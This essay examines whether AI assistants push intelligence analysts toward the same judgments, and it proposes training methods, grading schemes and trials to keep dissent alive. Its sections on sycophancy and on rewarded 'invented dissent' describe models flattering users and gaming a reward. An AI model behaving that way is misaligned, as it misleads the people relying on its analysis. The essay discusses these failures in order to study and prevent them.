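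*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty only resists a problem in the main objective. The reward doesn't favour variety, because a model that repeats one good answer earns the same average reward as a model that alternates among ten equally good ones. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by the model's probability of giving it, so that answers appear in proportion to their rewards. In the example of country X, "bluff" would appear 43% of the time, "limited raid" 35% and "invasion" 22%.

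This preserves the invasion hypothesis but more than doubles its original 10% share. Without a KL penalty, the method ignores the probability that the reference policy assigned to each answer. If the 10% reflected the evidence, the hypothesis now gets too much weight instead of too little. Adding a KL penalty moves the shares back towards their original values.

Another approach changes which examples the model learns from. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model to prefer a rare good answer over a common poor one. This made stories 74.6% more diverse while keeping quality about the same. The method can protect an unusual hypothesis only if the reward function rates it as good, and a function that has learned conventional wisdom may not.

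*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives in each answer. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, consulted several community-specific models and used another model to summarise their output. Training one model avoids the summary step, which could easily drop a minority view. But if that model misses a hypothesis, there is no other model to supply it.

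### Matching opinions or matching events

Training to match a distribution usually relies on surveys. The developer shows the model a question and a description of a group, then penalises the gap between the model's probabilities and the group's answers. Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, reduced this gap by up to 46% compared with earlier methods. An agency could use such a model to estimate how X's public would react to casualties.

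For forecasts, the training should match events instead of opinions. Suppose the model states a probability q that X will attack and receives a reward of 1 minus its Brier score. If the true probability is p, its average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The model's expected score is highest when the probability it states, q, equals the probability the evidence supports, p. A model with good reason to put the chance of invasion at 10% therefore scores better on average by stating 10% than by stating 1% or 33%, so training on this score favors keeping minority hypotheses at the weight the evidence gives them.

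In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) added a Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. The model's stated confidence became substantially better calibrated on several sets of questions, with no loss of accuracy. This seems the most suitable training method for factual estimates, but it needs many questions with known outcomes, which warning work seldom provides.

### Asking for several answers

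Analysts can get more varied answers without retraining the model by using Zhang and colleagues' verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers and a probability for each. A model asked for one joke tends to give its most typical joke, but when asked for five with probabilities, its most typical response is a list that spans several possibilities. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did. It did not reduce factual accuracy in the tests, and more capable models benefited more.

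If the software shows the whole list to all twenty analysts in an office, each at least reads the word "invasion", though they may all still start from the same list. If it instead draws one entry for each analyst according to the stated probabilities, a hypothesis listed at 10% has an 88% chance of reaching at least one of them. The whole list is safer for an analyst working alone, since she might otherwise see only an unlikely explanation.

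Other prompts work less well than one might expect. In a July audit, *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tried 19 arrangements on seven models, using 100 questions on contested subjects such as religion and gender politics. Another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and Yao measured how much the opinions differed in meaning.

Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect, as did raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Assigning an occupation in one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", widened the range of responses about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simple tricks. Adding age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and on some models it reduced variety, possibly because a fuller description prompts the model to produce a stereotype.

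Adding more simulated people helped more than describing each one more fully. When Yao split twenty simulated people into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group did not appear in another. Some of this difference is noise, since two random halves of the same set also differed by about 30%.

Follow-up questions helped every model, even when it was not assigned an occupation. A neutral prompt such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?" was enough. Discussion among simulated people helped less. Giving them detailed identities raised the number of kinds of opinion by 82% when each answered follow-up questions alone, but by only 15% when they could read one another's answers. Telling the group to disagree produced no wider a range of opinion than a neutral instruction did.

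An agency might therefore do better to ask for the views of a logistics officer, a treaty lawyer and a provincial governor than for "diverse perspectives". But Yao measured only the range of opinions, which implausible or irrelevant opinions would also widen. Simulating a logistics officer adds no information about the fuel depot beyond what the model already has. The simulated officer's answer may raise a consideration that analysts have missed, but an official shouldn't count it as independent evidence.

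### Training against sycophancy

The reward formula also shows how sycophancy arises. Suppose the logistics specialist tells the model that she expects an invasion, and the reward function adds 1.0 to any answer that agrees with the user. This raises the reward for "invasion" from 0.5 to 1.5. At β = 0.2, the model gives her that answer 63% of the time, compared with 1.1% if it ignored her opinion.

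Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal keeping sycophancy in check. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the episode as an example of a model not behaving as its developer's published rules say it should. OpenAI withdrew the update and, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, wrote that personality and behaviour problems "should be launch blocking".

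To train GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5.

The improvement may be uneven across subjects. In Anthropic's 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quotes, sycophancy appeared in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, far more than in other areas. Political opinion is another difficult case. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI acknowledges that people giving feedback during training tend to prefer answers that match their own politics. The company reported that GPT-5 was 30% less biased than earlier models on its own political test.

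None of this training protects minority views by itself. If developers remove the bonus for agreement from the example, the specialist's chance of hearing "invasion" falls back from 63% to 1.1%, the same as everyone else's. The model no longer flatters her, but it steers her towards the majority view. A developer would have to reward the model for responding to her evidence about the fuel depot and ignoring her stated opinion.

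### A system trained to find agreement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had nearly the opposite aim in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a divided group can endorse.

Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement. Members critique it, and the system repeats the process with their critiques to produce a revised statement.

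In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often moved towards a shared position afterwards.

Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to trace how opinions and critiques affected the system's statements. They found that successful statements incorporated the minority's critiques while respecting the majority's position. Dissenters often get worse treatment than this when agencies coordinate.

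Even so, the system's aim is wrong for an intelligence estimate, because a statement that everyone can endorse may leave out the point in dispute. In 2002, every agency could have accepted that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes "with possible nuclear uses". That statement would have been true but would have concealed the Energy Department's dissent. An agency could still borrow the system's step of having members criticise a draft, as long as it kept the critiques and printed any that the revision did not resolve.

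### What developers ask of their models

Several developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) says that models should present the strongest arguments for each position on a contested topic, and give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there is no valid opposing view, they should answer plainly, without false neutrality. They should not steer users by leaving out viewpoints, and should generally argue for any position on request.

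The majority view can have weaker evidence than a minority view, as it did in the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes. A model that weighted views by how widely they were accepted would have repeated the majority's error. An agency could reasonably instruct its own assistant to weight views by evidence alone and to report separately how many offices hold each one.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance is now organised around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. Objectivity remains the default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,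 Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes new guidance that the model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences. The model can raise them but should not replace the user's judgment with its own.

That would suit an analyst who has forgotten the fuel depot. But developers can override the default, and the 2025 version notes that users may not know when a developer has done this. An agency that sets the standing instructions for every analyst's assistant is in the developer's position, so one badly worded sentence about X's intentions could bias all twenty answers.

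The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks Claude to be calibrated, to volunteer useful information and to avoid deliberately vague answers that placate people. It calls for balance on questions where informed people disagree, but says that this does not justify false balance. It also notes that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

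These documents describe aims that models only partly meet. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the whole Spec, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company says its models do not yet fully reflect the 2026 version either. A perfect score would not rule out convergence, because a model could give all twenty analysts the same candid, balanced answer.

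### False balance and invented dissent

Training for variety could make analysts take weak ideas too seriously. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of invasion. The table shows how much worse a forecast scores, on average, if an analyst takes one of the other figures as the probability. The Brier score is the squared error. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident misses much more severely.

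| Probability given to invasion | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1% (ordinary reward, β = 0.2) | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| 22% (in proportion to reward) | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| 33% (equal weight for all three) | 0.054 | 0.15 |

Giving the three explanations equal weight is about seven times as harmful as nearly dropping the invasion explanation under the Brier score, and about equally harmful under the logarithmic score. Moderate exaggeration is much less harmful than either mistake under the logarithmic score. The objection is therefore strong against equal weighting under both scores, but its strength against a modest tilt towards neglected hypotheses depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm.

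Printing the probabilities helps but may not be enough. Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, told people how many experts took each side of various issues. Those who also read a comment from an expert on each side were worse at telling apart the issues on which experts largely agreed and those on which they were divided, even though they had seen the numbers. An assistant that writes "invasion: 10%" and then gives invasion as many persuasive paragraphs as the bluff could have a similar effect.

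Yet an unlikely attack may deserve more space than its probability suggests, because officials need to know what to watch for. The assistant could use that space for indicators, such as ammunition leaving the depots, rather than arguments that an attack is coming. Directive 203 already calls for such indicators.

Models can produce false balance without diversity training, and the neutral essays by heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment may be an example. A model can also sound even-handed while leaving out the minority hypothesis, for instance by weighing two versions of the bluff against each other.

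Invented dissent is harder to detect than false balance, because a capable model can write a plausible case for almost anything. Suppose the evidence supports a serious alternative in only 20 of 100 drafts. A model rewarded for including a dissent every time will invent one in the other 80. Analysts who check will find that four out of five dissents are worthless, and may stop reading the rest.

A better reward would give the model credit for an alternative only if the model named a report that the alternative explains better than the main judgment does, or an assumption that, if wrong, would change the conclusion. The model would also earn credit for writing that it had found no plausible alternative, if a separate reviewer agreed. For country X, "the fuel depot holds more than a bluff needs" would earn credit, but "some observers might expect an invasion" would not, because it names no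 report and no observer.

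## Testing whether an assistant preserves dissent

A developer who trains a model to back every alternative with evidence, then grades its answers one at a time, can miss that they all offer the same alternative. Suppose twenty analysts ask this model about country X. Each time, it cites its reports correctly, judges a bluff most likely, offers a limited raid as the alternative and lists signs that would point to a raid. A grader gives all twenty answers top marks. None of them mentions an invasion, but the grader can't detect this pattern because her mark for each answer doesn't depend on the other nineteen.

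### Grading answers against Directive 203

Tests based on the US analytic standards have this limitation. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon 2024) lists what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203. To meet the standard on separating evidence from judgment, the tool must cite documents the analyst can open, and it must keep facts apart from interpretation. For example, it should report that a suspected spy ran red lights before it calls his driving evasive. To meet the standard on alternatives, it must offer a plausible one, state the assumptions behind it, and explain why it is weaker than the main judgment.

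McMahon, a US government analyst, wrote these criteria for a simple experiment but reported no results. He also wants the directive to require that analysts using generative AI "rely on their own, independent judgment". Twenty analysts could each follow that rule sincerely and still agree because they had all read the same AI answer.

John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the scale that ODNI uses for analysts' reports and compared the results with those of human analysts, according to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026). The models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions. Their highest ratings were for analysis of alternatives, relevance and clear argument. A manager could easily take the good rating for analysis of alternatives as evidence that dissent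 is safe, because it is the one standard that seems to protect minority hypotheses.

ODNI also grades human work one product at a time. According to Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, its evaluators sample each agency's reports and rate them on a four-point scale for each standard. The grades are also noisy. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people experienced in marking essays grade 64 reports on invented problems, using a lightly adapted version of ODNI's scale. Reliability was 0.37 for a single grader and 0.61 for the average of three, on a coefficient that is near 0 when scores depend mostly on who is grading and 1 when all graders agree. Marcoci and colleagues therefore recommend using at least three graders.

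Practice seems to make grading more reliable. In Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman's *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, three graders had a reliability of 0.29 without training and 0.61 after a 45-minute exercise, though the second figure comes from only ten reports and is very uncertain. The experiments did not test whether reports with higher grades contain more accurate judgments.

### Measures for an institution

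To measure dissent in an office, an agency needs to know what each analyst thought and when. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an article by practitioners building an AI-based intelligence service, proposes recording every judgment as the analyst makes it, never revising the record, and scoring it once the outcome is known. The practitioners acknowledge that they don't yet have a long track record. An agency could calculate five things from such a record of judgments.

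An agency testing an assistant should first score accuracy at three levels: the average analyst, the pooled forecast and the probability in the finished product. Policymakers see only the last. If the pooled forecast is more accurate than the probability in the product, the agency is losing information during drafting or coordination.

Error correlation must be adjusted for question difficulty, because hard questions make everyone err in the same direction. One way is to subtract the average error of unassisted analysts from each assisted analyst's error on the same question. Suppose unassisted analysts put the chance of an attack by X at 40% on average, while three assisted analysts say 28%, 30% and 31%. If X attacks, the assisted analysts' errors are −72, −70 and −69 points, and the unassisted average is −60. Subtracting that average leaves −12, −10 and −9. The agency then calculates how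 strongly these remainders correlate between analysts over many questions.

The unassisted group has to be fairly large, because any noise in its average affects every remainder and makes the remainders correlate even if the assistant has no effect. The adjusted correlation also rises when an assistant leads everyone towards the truth, so a rise is a concern only if accuracy hasn't improved.

A third measure is the share of analysts who listed the hypothesis that proved true, with a limit on the length of the list so that nobody can list everything. The agency should also count the questions on which nobody listed the true hypothesis, because the average share can hide them. For example, six of twenty analysts in one office might list the true hypothesis on each of 100 questions, while in another office all twenty list it on 30 questions and nobody lists it on the other 70. Both offices average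 30%.

An agency can run exercises to test whether facts known to only one analyst survive. It gives each analyst a few such facts, then checks which ones appear in her draft, the coordinated text and the final product. Some of the facts should be irrelevant, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by including everything.

Finally, the agency can compare private estimates with the product. If the product's judgment is "unlikely" but four analysts had privately written "likely", the agency can check how many of the four filed a dissent and how many got a reply that addressed their evidence. This is more informative than the number of dissents alone, which could be low because analysts agree or because they are afraid to object. Another useful warning is a dissent deficit, meaning fewer splits than independent judges would produce.

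### Why more spread is a poor target

None of these measures rewards disagreement for its own sake. In a hypothetical set of 100 military build-ups, 20 end in an attack. Five analysts can't tell the build-ups apart, so each gives the same estimate every time. Their agency tries two assistants. The first urges the two most worried analysts to make the strongest possible case for an attack. The second tells all five that 20% of past build-ups ended in an attack, and each analyst moves halfway to that figure.

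| | Estimates (%) | Spread (standard deviation, points) | Pooled forecast | Pooled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 14.1 | 30% | 0.170 |
| First assistant | 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 | 27.9 | 42% | 0.208 |
| Second assistant | 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 | 7.1 | 25% | 0.163 |

The first assistant nearly doubles the spread and makes the pooled forecast worse. The second halves the spread and improves the forecast, bringing its score close to the 0.160 that these analysts would get by always saying 20%. An agency that rewarded spread would choose the wrong assistant. Douven likewise defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors "rather than mere spread among the estimates".

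The second assistant's approach resembles a method in Jackisch's *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (2026), a paper from the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service. An analyst starts from how often similar events have happened, then moves away from that base rate only as far as her confidence in the evidence about this case justifies. The adjustment would do harm if it were automatic. If the analyst at 50% had seen a fuel depot that the others didn't know about, moving her estimate halfway to 20% would discard part of what she knew.

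### A trial with four conditions

An agency could use these measures to find out which way of using an assistant works best, provided it tests each way on the same questions. One feasible design, which nobody seems to have run, would divide 48 analysts into four groups of twelve. All four groups would answer every question, each under a different condition, and the groups would rotate conditions from question to question.

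| Condition | What the twelve analysts do |
|---|---|
| No assistant | Read the reports, record an estimate, then review it once |
| Shared assistant | Ask the same model before recording an estimate |
| Judgment first | Record an estimate and a reason, ask that same model, then revise |
| Different models | Ask first, with four analysts on each of three models |

Each question produces a pooled forecast under all four conditions, so hard questions affect every condition equally. Rotating groups across the conditions prevents one strong group from making a single condition look good. The first condition includes a review because people may improve their estimates just by looking at them again. In the judgment-first condition, the researchers should score both estimates.

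For each question, experimenters should pick the shared model at random from the three models in the last condition. If the shared condition always used the best of the three, comparing the two conditions would mix the effect of variety with the effect of model quality.

The three models should also be about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that the best combinations were of accurate models that differed from one another, and that Grok 4 contributed more than its accuracy alone would suggest. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combined forecasts about new ventures rarely beat those of the best single model, and that adding weaker forecasters often made the result worse.

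All three models should search the same collection of reports, and the software should record which reports each model used. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that tests of several AI agents report both how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps. Without measuring the overlap, an agency couldn't tell whether analysts agreed because of the model or because of its search tool.

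Before the trial starts, the researchers should name one main outcome, and the pooled Brier score is the natural choice. They can treat the other measures as secondary.

Analysts will know whether they have an assistant, but they don't need to know whether their colleagues have the same one. The software can give all three models the same interface and hide their names. The people who grade drafts and lists of hypotheses shouldn't know which condition produced them. An editor can first remove phrases typical of a model, and the graders can then guess the condition. If they guess correctly much more than a quarter of the time, the blinding has failed.

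The number of questions depends on how much the difference between two conditions varies from one question to the next. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference in pooled Brier scores, and d the smallest average difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% level, the trial needs about

7.85 × (s/d)²

questions. If s is 0.10 and d is 0.02, that is 196. Comparing the shared assistant with each of the other three conditions calls for a stricter threshold, which raises the number to about 260. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take four times as many. The value of s is a guess, and a pilot with about 40 questions could replace it with an estimate. Recruiting more analysts would make each pooled forecast steadier but can't replace questions, the shortage that left Spiro's study of Metaculus forecasters with so little power.

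*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) describes a trial of similar size and structure run on models. Groups of three models forecast the answers to 202 resolved questions before and after seeing one another's reasoning. The groups used either the same model or different ones, with either shared or divided information, in every combination, and their forecasts were compared on the same questions. A trial with people would take longer. At 20 minutes a question, 260 questions would take each analyst about 87 hours, and all 48 analysts together about two working years. Spread over a year, each would answer five questions a week.

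To test what happens to a privately held fact during coordination, which forecasting questions can't do, the same analysts could form twelve teams of four and work through half-day cases, with each team writing and agreeing on a short assessment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Córdova and colleagues found for facilitators (an increase from 33% to 57% correct), the trial would need about 64 results in each condition. With four conditions, every team would have to complete 21 cases, which is probably too many. Counting how many of the planted facts appear in the assessment gives more information per case than marking it right or wrong, so fewer cases might be enough, but the exercise would still detect only large effects.

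### Rare events, secrecy and slow answers

If 2% of build-ups end in an attack, 260 questions about build-ups would include about five attacks, too few to show which condition gives better warning. The trial should therefore also ask about more common events that tend to come before an attack, such as a call-up of reservists.

A test could use replayed cases, half of which ended in an attack. The researchers should tell analysts this proportion, because otherwise only those who worked it out would raise their estimates. They should report misses and false alarms separately, since an average over such a sample would be a poor guide to performance when attacks are rare. The most important figure would be the number of attacks that nobody in a group listed as a possibility.

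Secrecy is easier to handle if most of the trial uses public questions and invented cases. A smaller trial on the agency's classified network could then check whether the results hold with secret reports. The agency could publish the method and overall results without revealing any report. van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, noted that the document describing ODNI's rating scale did not appear to be publicly available, which makes the scale harder for outsiders to improve.

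The office that bought the assistant shouldn't run the trial. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set a good precedent with REASON, a programme to build software that suggests evidence, including contrary evidence, for analysts' draft reports. It planned for a separate team to test whether the software led to better reports. But that test judges one report at a time, so it would not show whether every analyst had received the same contrary evidence.

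To get results within a year or so, the trial needs questions that resolve within about 90 days. Policymakers may care most about longer-term questions, such as whether a regime will survive the decade, so the agency can also ask a few of those, seal the answers and score them later. It may never learn a foreign leader's true motive, so it needs invented cases to test whether analysts list the right one.

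### Checks after deployment

Even a good trial's results would go out of date as vendors replace their models and analysts change their habits, so an agency would need to keep checking for convergence even when its judgments still seemed sound.

The audit logs that Pfaff proposed could also track the model's influence. A useful log would contain the analyst's first estimate, her question, the model's answer and her final estimate. It shouldn't rely on the model's explanation of its answer, which The Cipher Brief's practitioners point out may not reflect how the model reached it. Bishop describes how human editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labelled their changes to drafts by tradecraft standard, to measure how much editing affected quality. An agency could label changes that came from a model in the same way.

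The agency can't tell from a log whether the assistant influenced an analyst or the analyst already agreed with it. It could find out by randomising something harmless, such as the order in which the assistant lists equally plausible hypotheses. If analysts' main judgments vary with the order, the assistant is influencing them. Anthropic's researchers used a similar method when they secretly gave an AI agent random preferences.

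After every analyst has an assistant, an agency could still compare assisted and unassisted work by having analysts occasionally work without AI. Software could pick one question in ten at random and assign a random half of the office to answer it unaided. With 100 such questions a year and the same assumptions as before, the agency could detect a difference of about 0.028 in the pooled Brier score. It would also learn whether analysts were losing the ability to work alone. This is still a proposal, but experiments use unassisted groups for the same purpose.

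An agency could also rerun past intelligence failures by giving analysts and their assistants the reports available in October 1973 or October 2002. However, the analysts already know how those cases ended, and any current model's training data describes the outcomes. Changing the names and dates helps a little. A better control is to ask the model which historical case the file comes from and discard the file if it answers correctly.

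The agency could also write a second version of each file, changing a few reports so that the opposite answer is correct. A model that gives the historical answer to both versions is relying on its memory of the case rather than on the reports. Failures that happened after the model's training ended reduce the risk that it already knows the outcome, provided its search tool can't find later articles. Forecasting researchers already use some of these controls. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* avoided the problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. No published replay of an intelligence failure seems to test a whole office with its assistants.

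An agency can test whether analysts still check the assistant's output by planting errors in an exercise. The assistant might misquote one report or cite a real report that doesn't support its claim. The agency would count how many analysts notice and record whether the error reaches the final product. Researchers have often given people wrong AI advice in experiments, but no agency appears to have published an exercise like this. The errors must never enter live work, and the organisers should tell participants about them afterwards.

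Someone outside the office should look at all these results together. The DoD Inspector General (2023) evaluated how far several military intelligence centres had trained their staff in Directive 203 and put it into practice. In a similar review, inspectors could check whether those centres' analysts still reach different judgments before coordination. McMahon also proposes a pre-mortem, in which one committee imagines how agencies will use an AI tool and a second works out how that could lead to an intelligence failure. The exercise would cost little and could begin before an agency buys anything.

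### Time and paperwork

All this takes time that analysts may not have. HSToday notes that many of the structured techniques they are already encouraged to use require substantial extra time. The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform* cites the view of Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, that an assessment is useless if it arrives too late. An office with two hours to report on X's brigades should not spend one of them on dissent procedures.

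Recording a first judgment takes less time than the other checks. If twenty analysts each spend five minutes on each of three questions a week, the total is five hours a week. An agency could require it for every major assessment and a random sample of routine ones, and reserve the slower checks for a few exercises a year.

The greater risk is that dissent becomes a formality. Once managers count dissents, analysts will supply them, and the assistant can write a respectable one in seconds. Borek and Marcotte's results suggest that it would be rated well. Every product would then include an alternative that nobody believed and a polite but unconsidered reply.

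Setting no target for the number of dissents would remove some of the incentive to file token ones. A reviewer could also pick a few dissents each quarter and ask the dissenter which report had made her disagree and whether the reply had addressed that report. She could ask the drafter what would have changed his mind. An analyst who had copied her dissent from the assistant would find the first question hard to answer. If 200 dissents in a row had not changed a single probability or prompted anyone to look for new evidence, the agency should suspect that people were only filling in the form.
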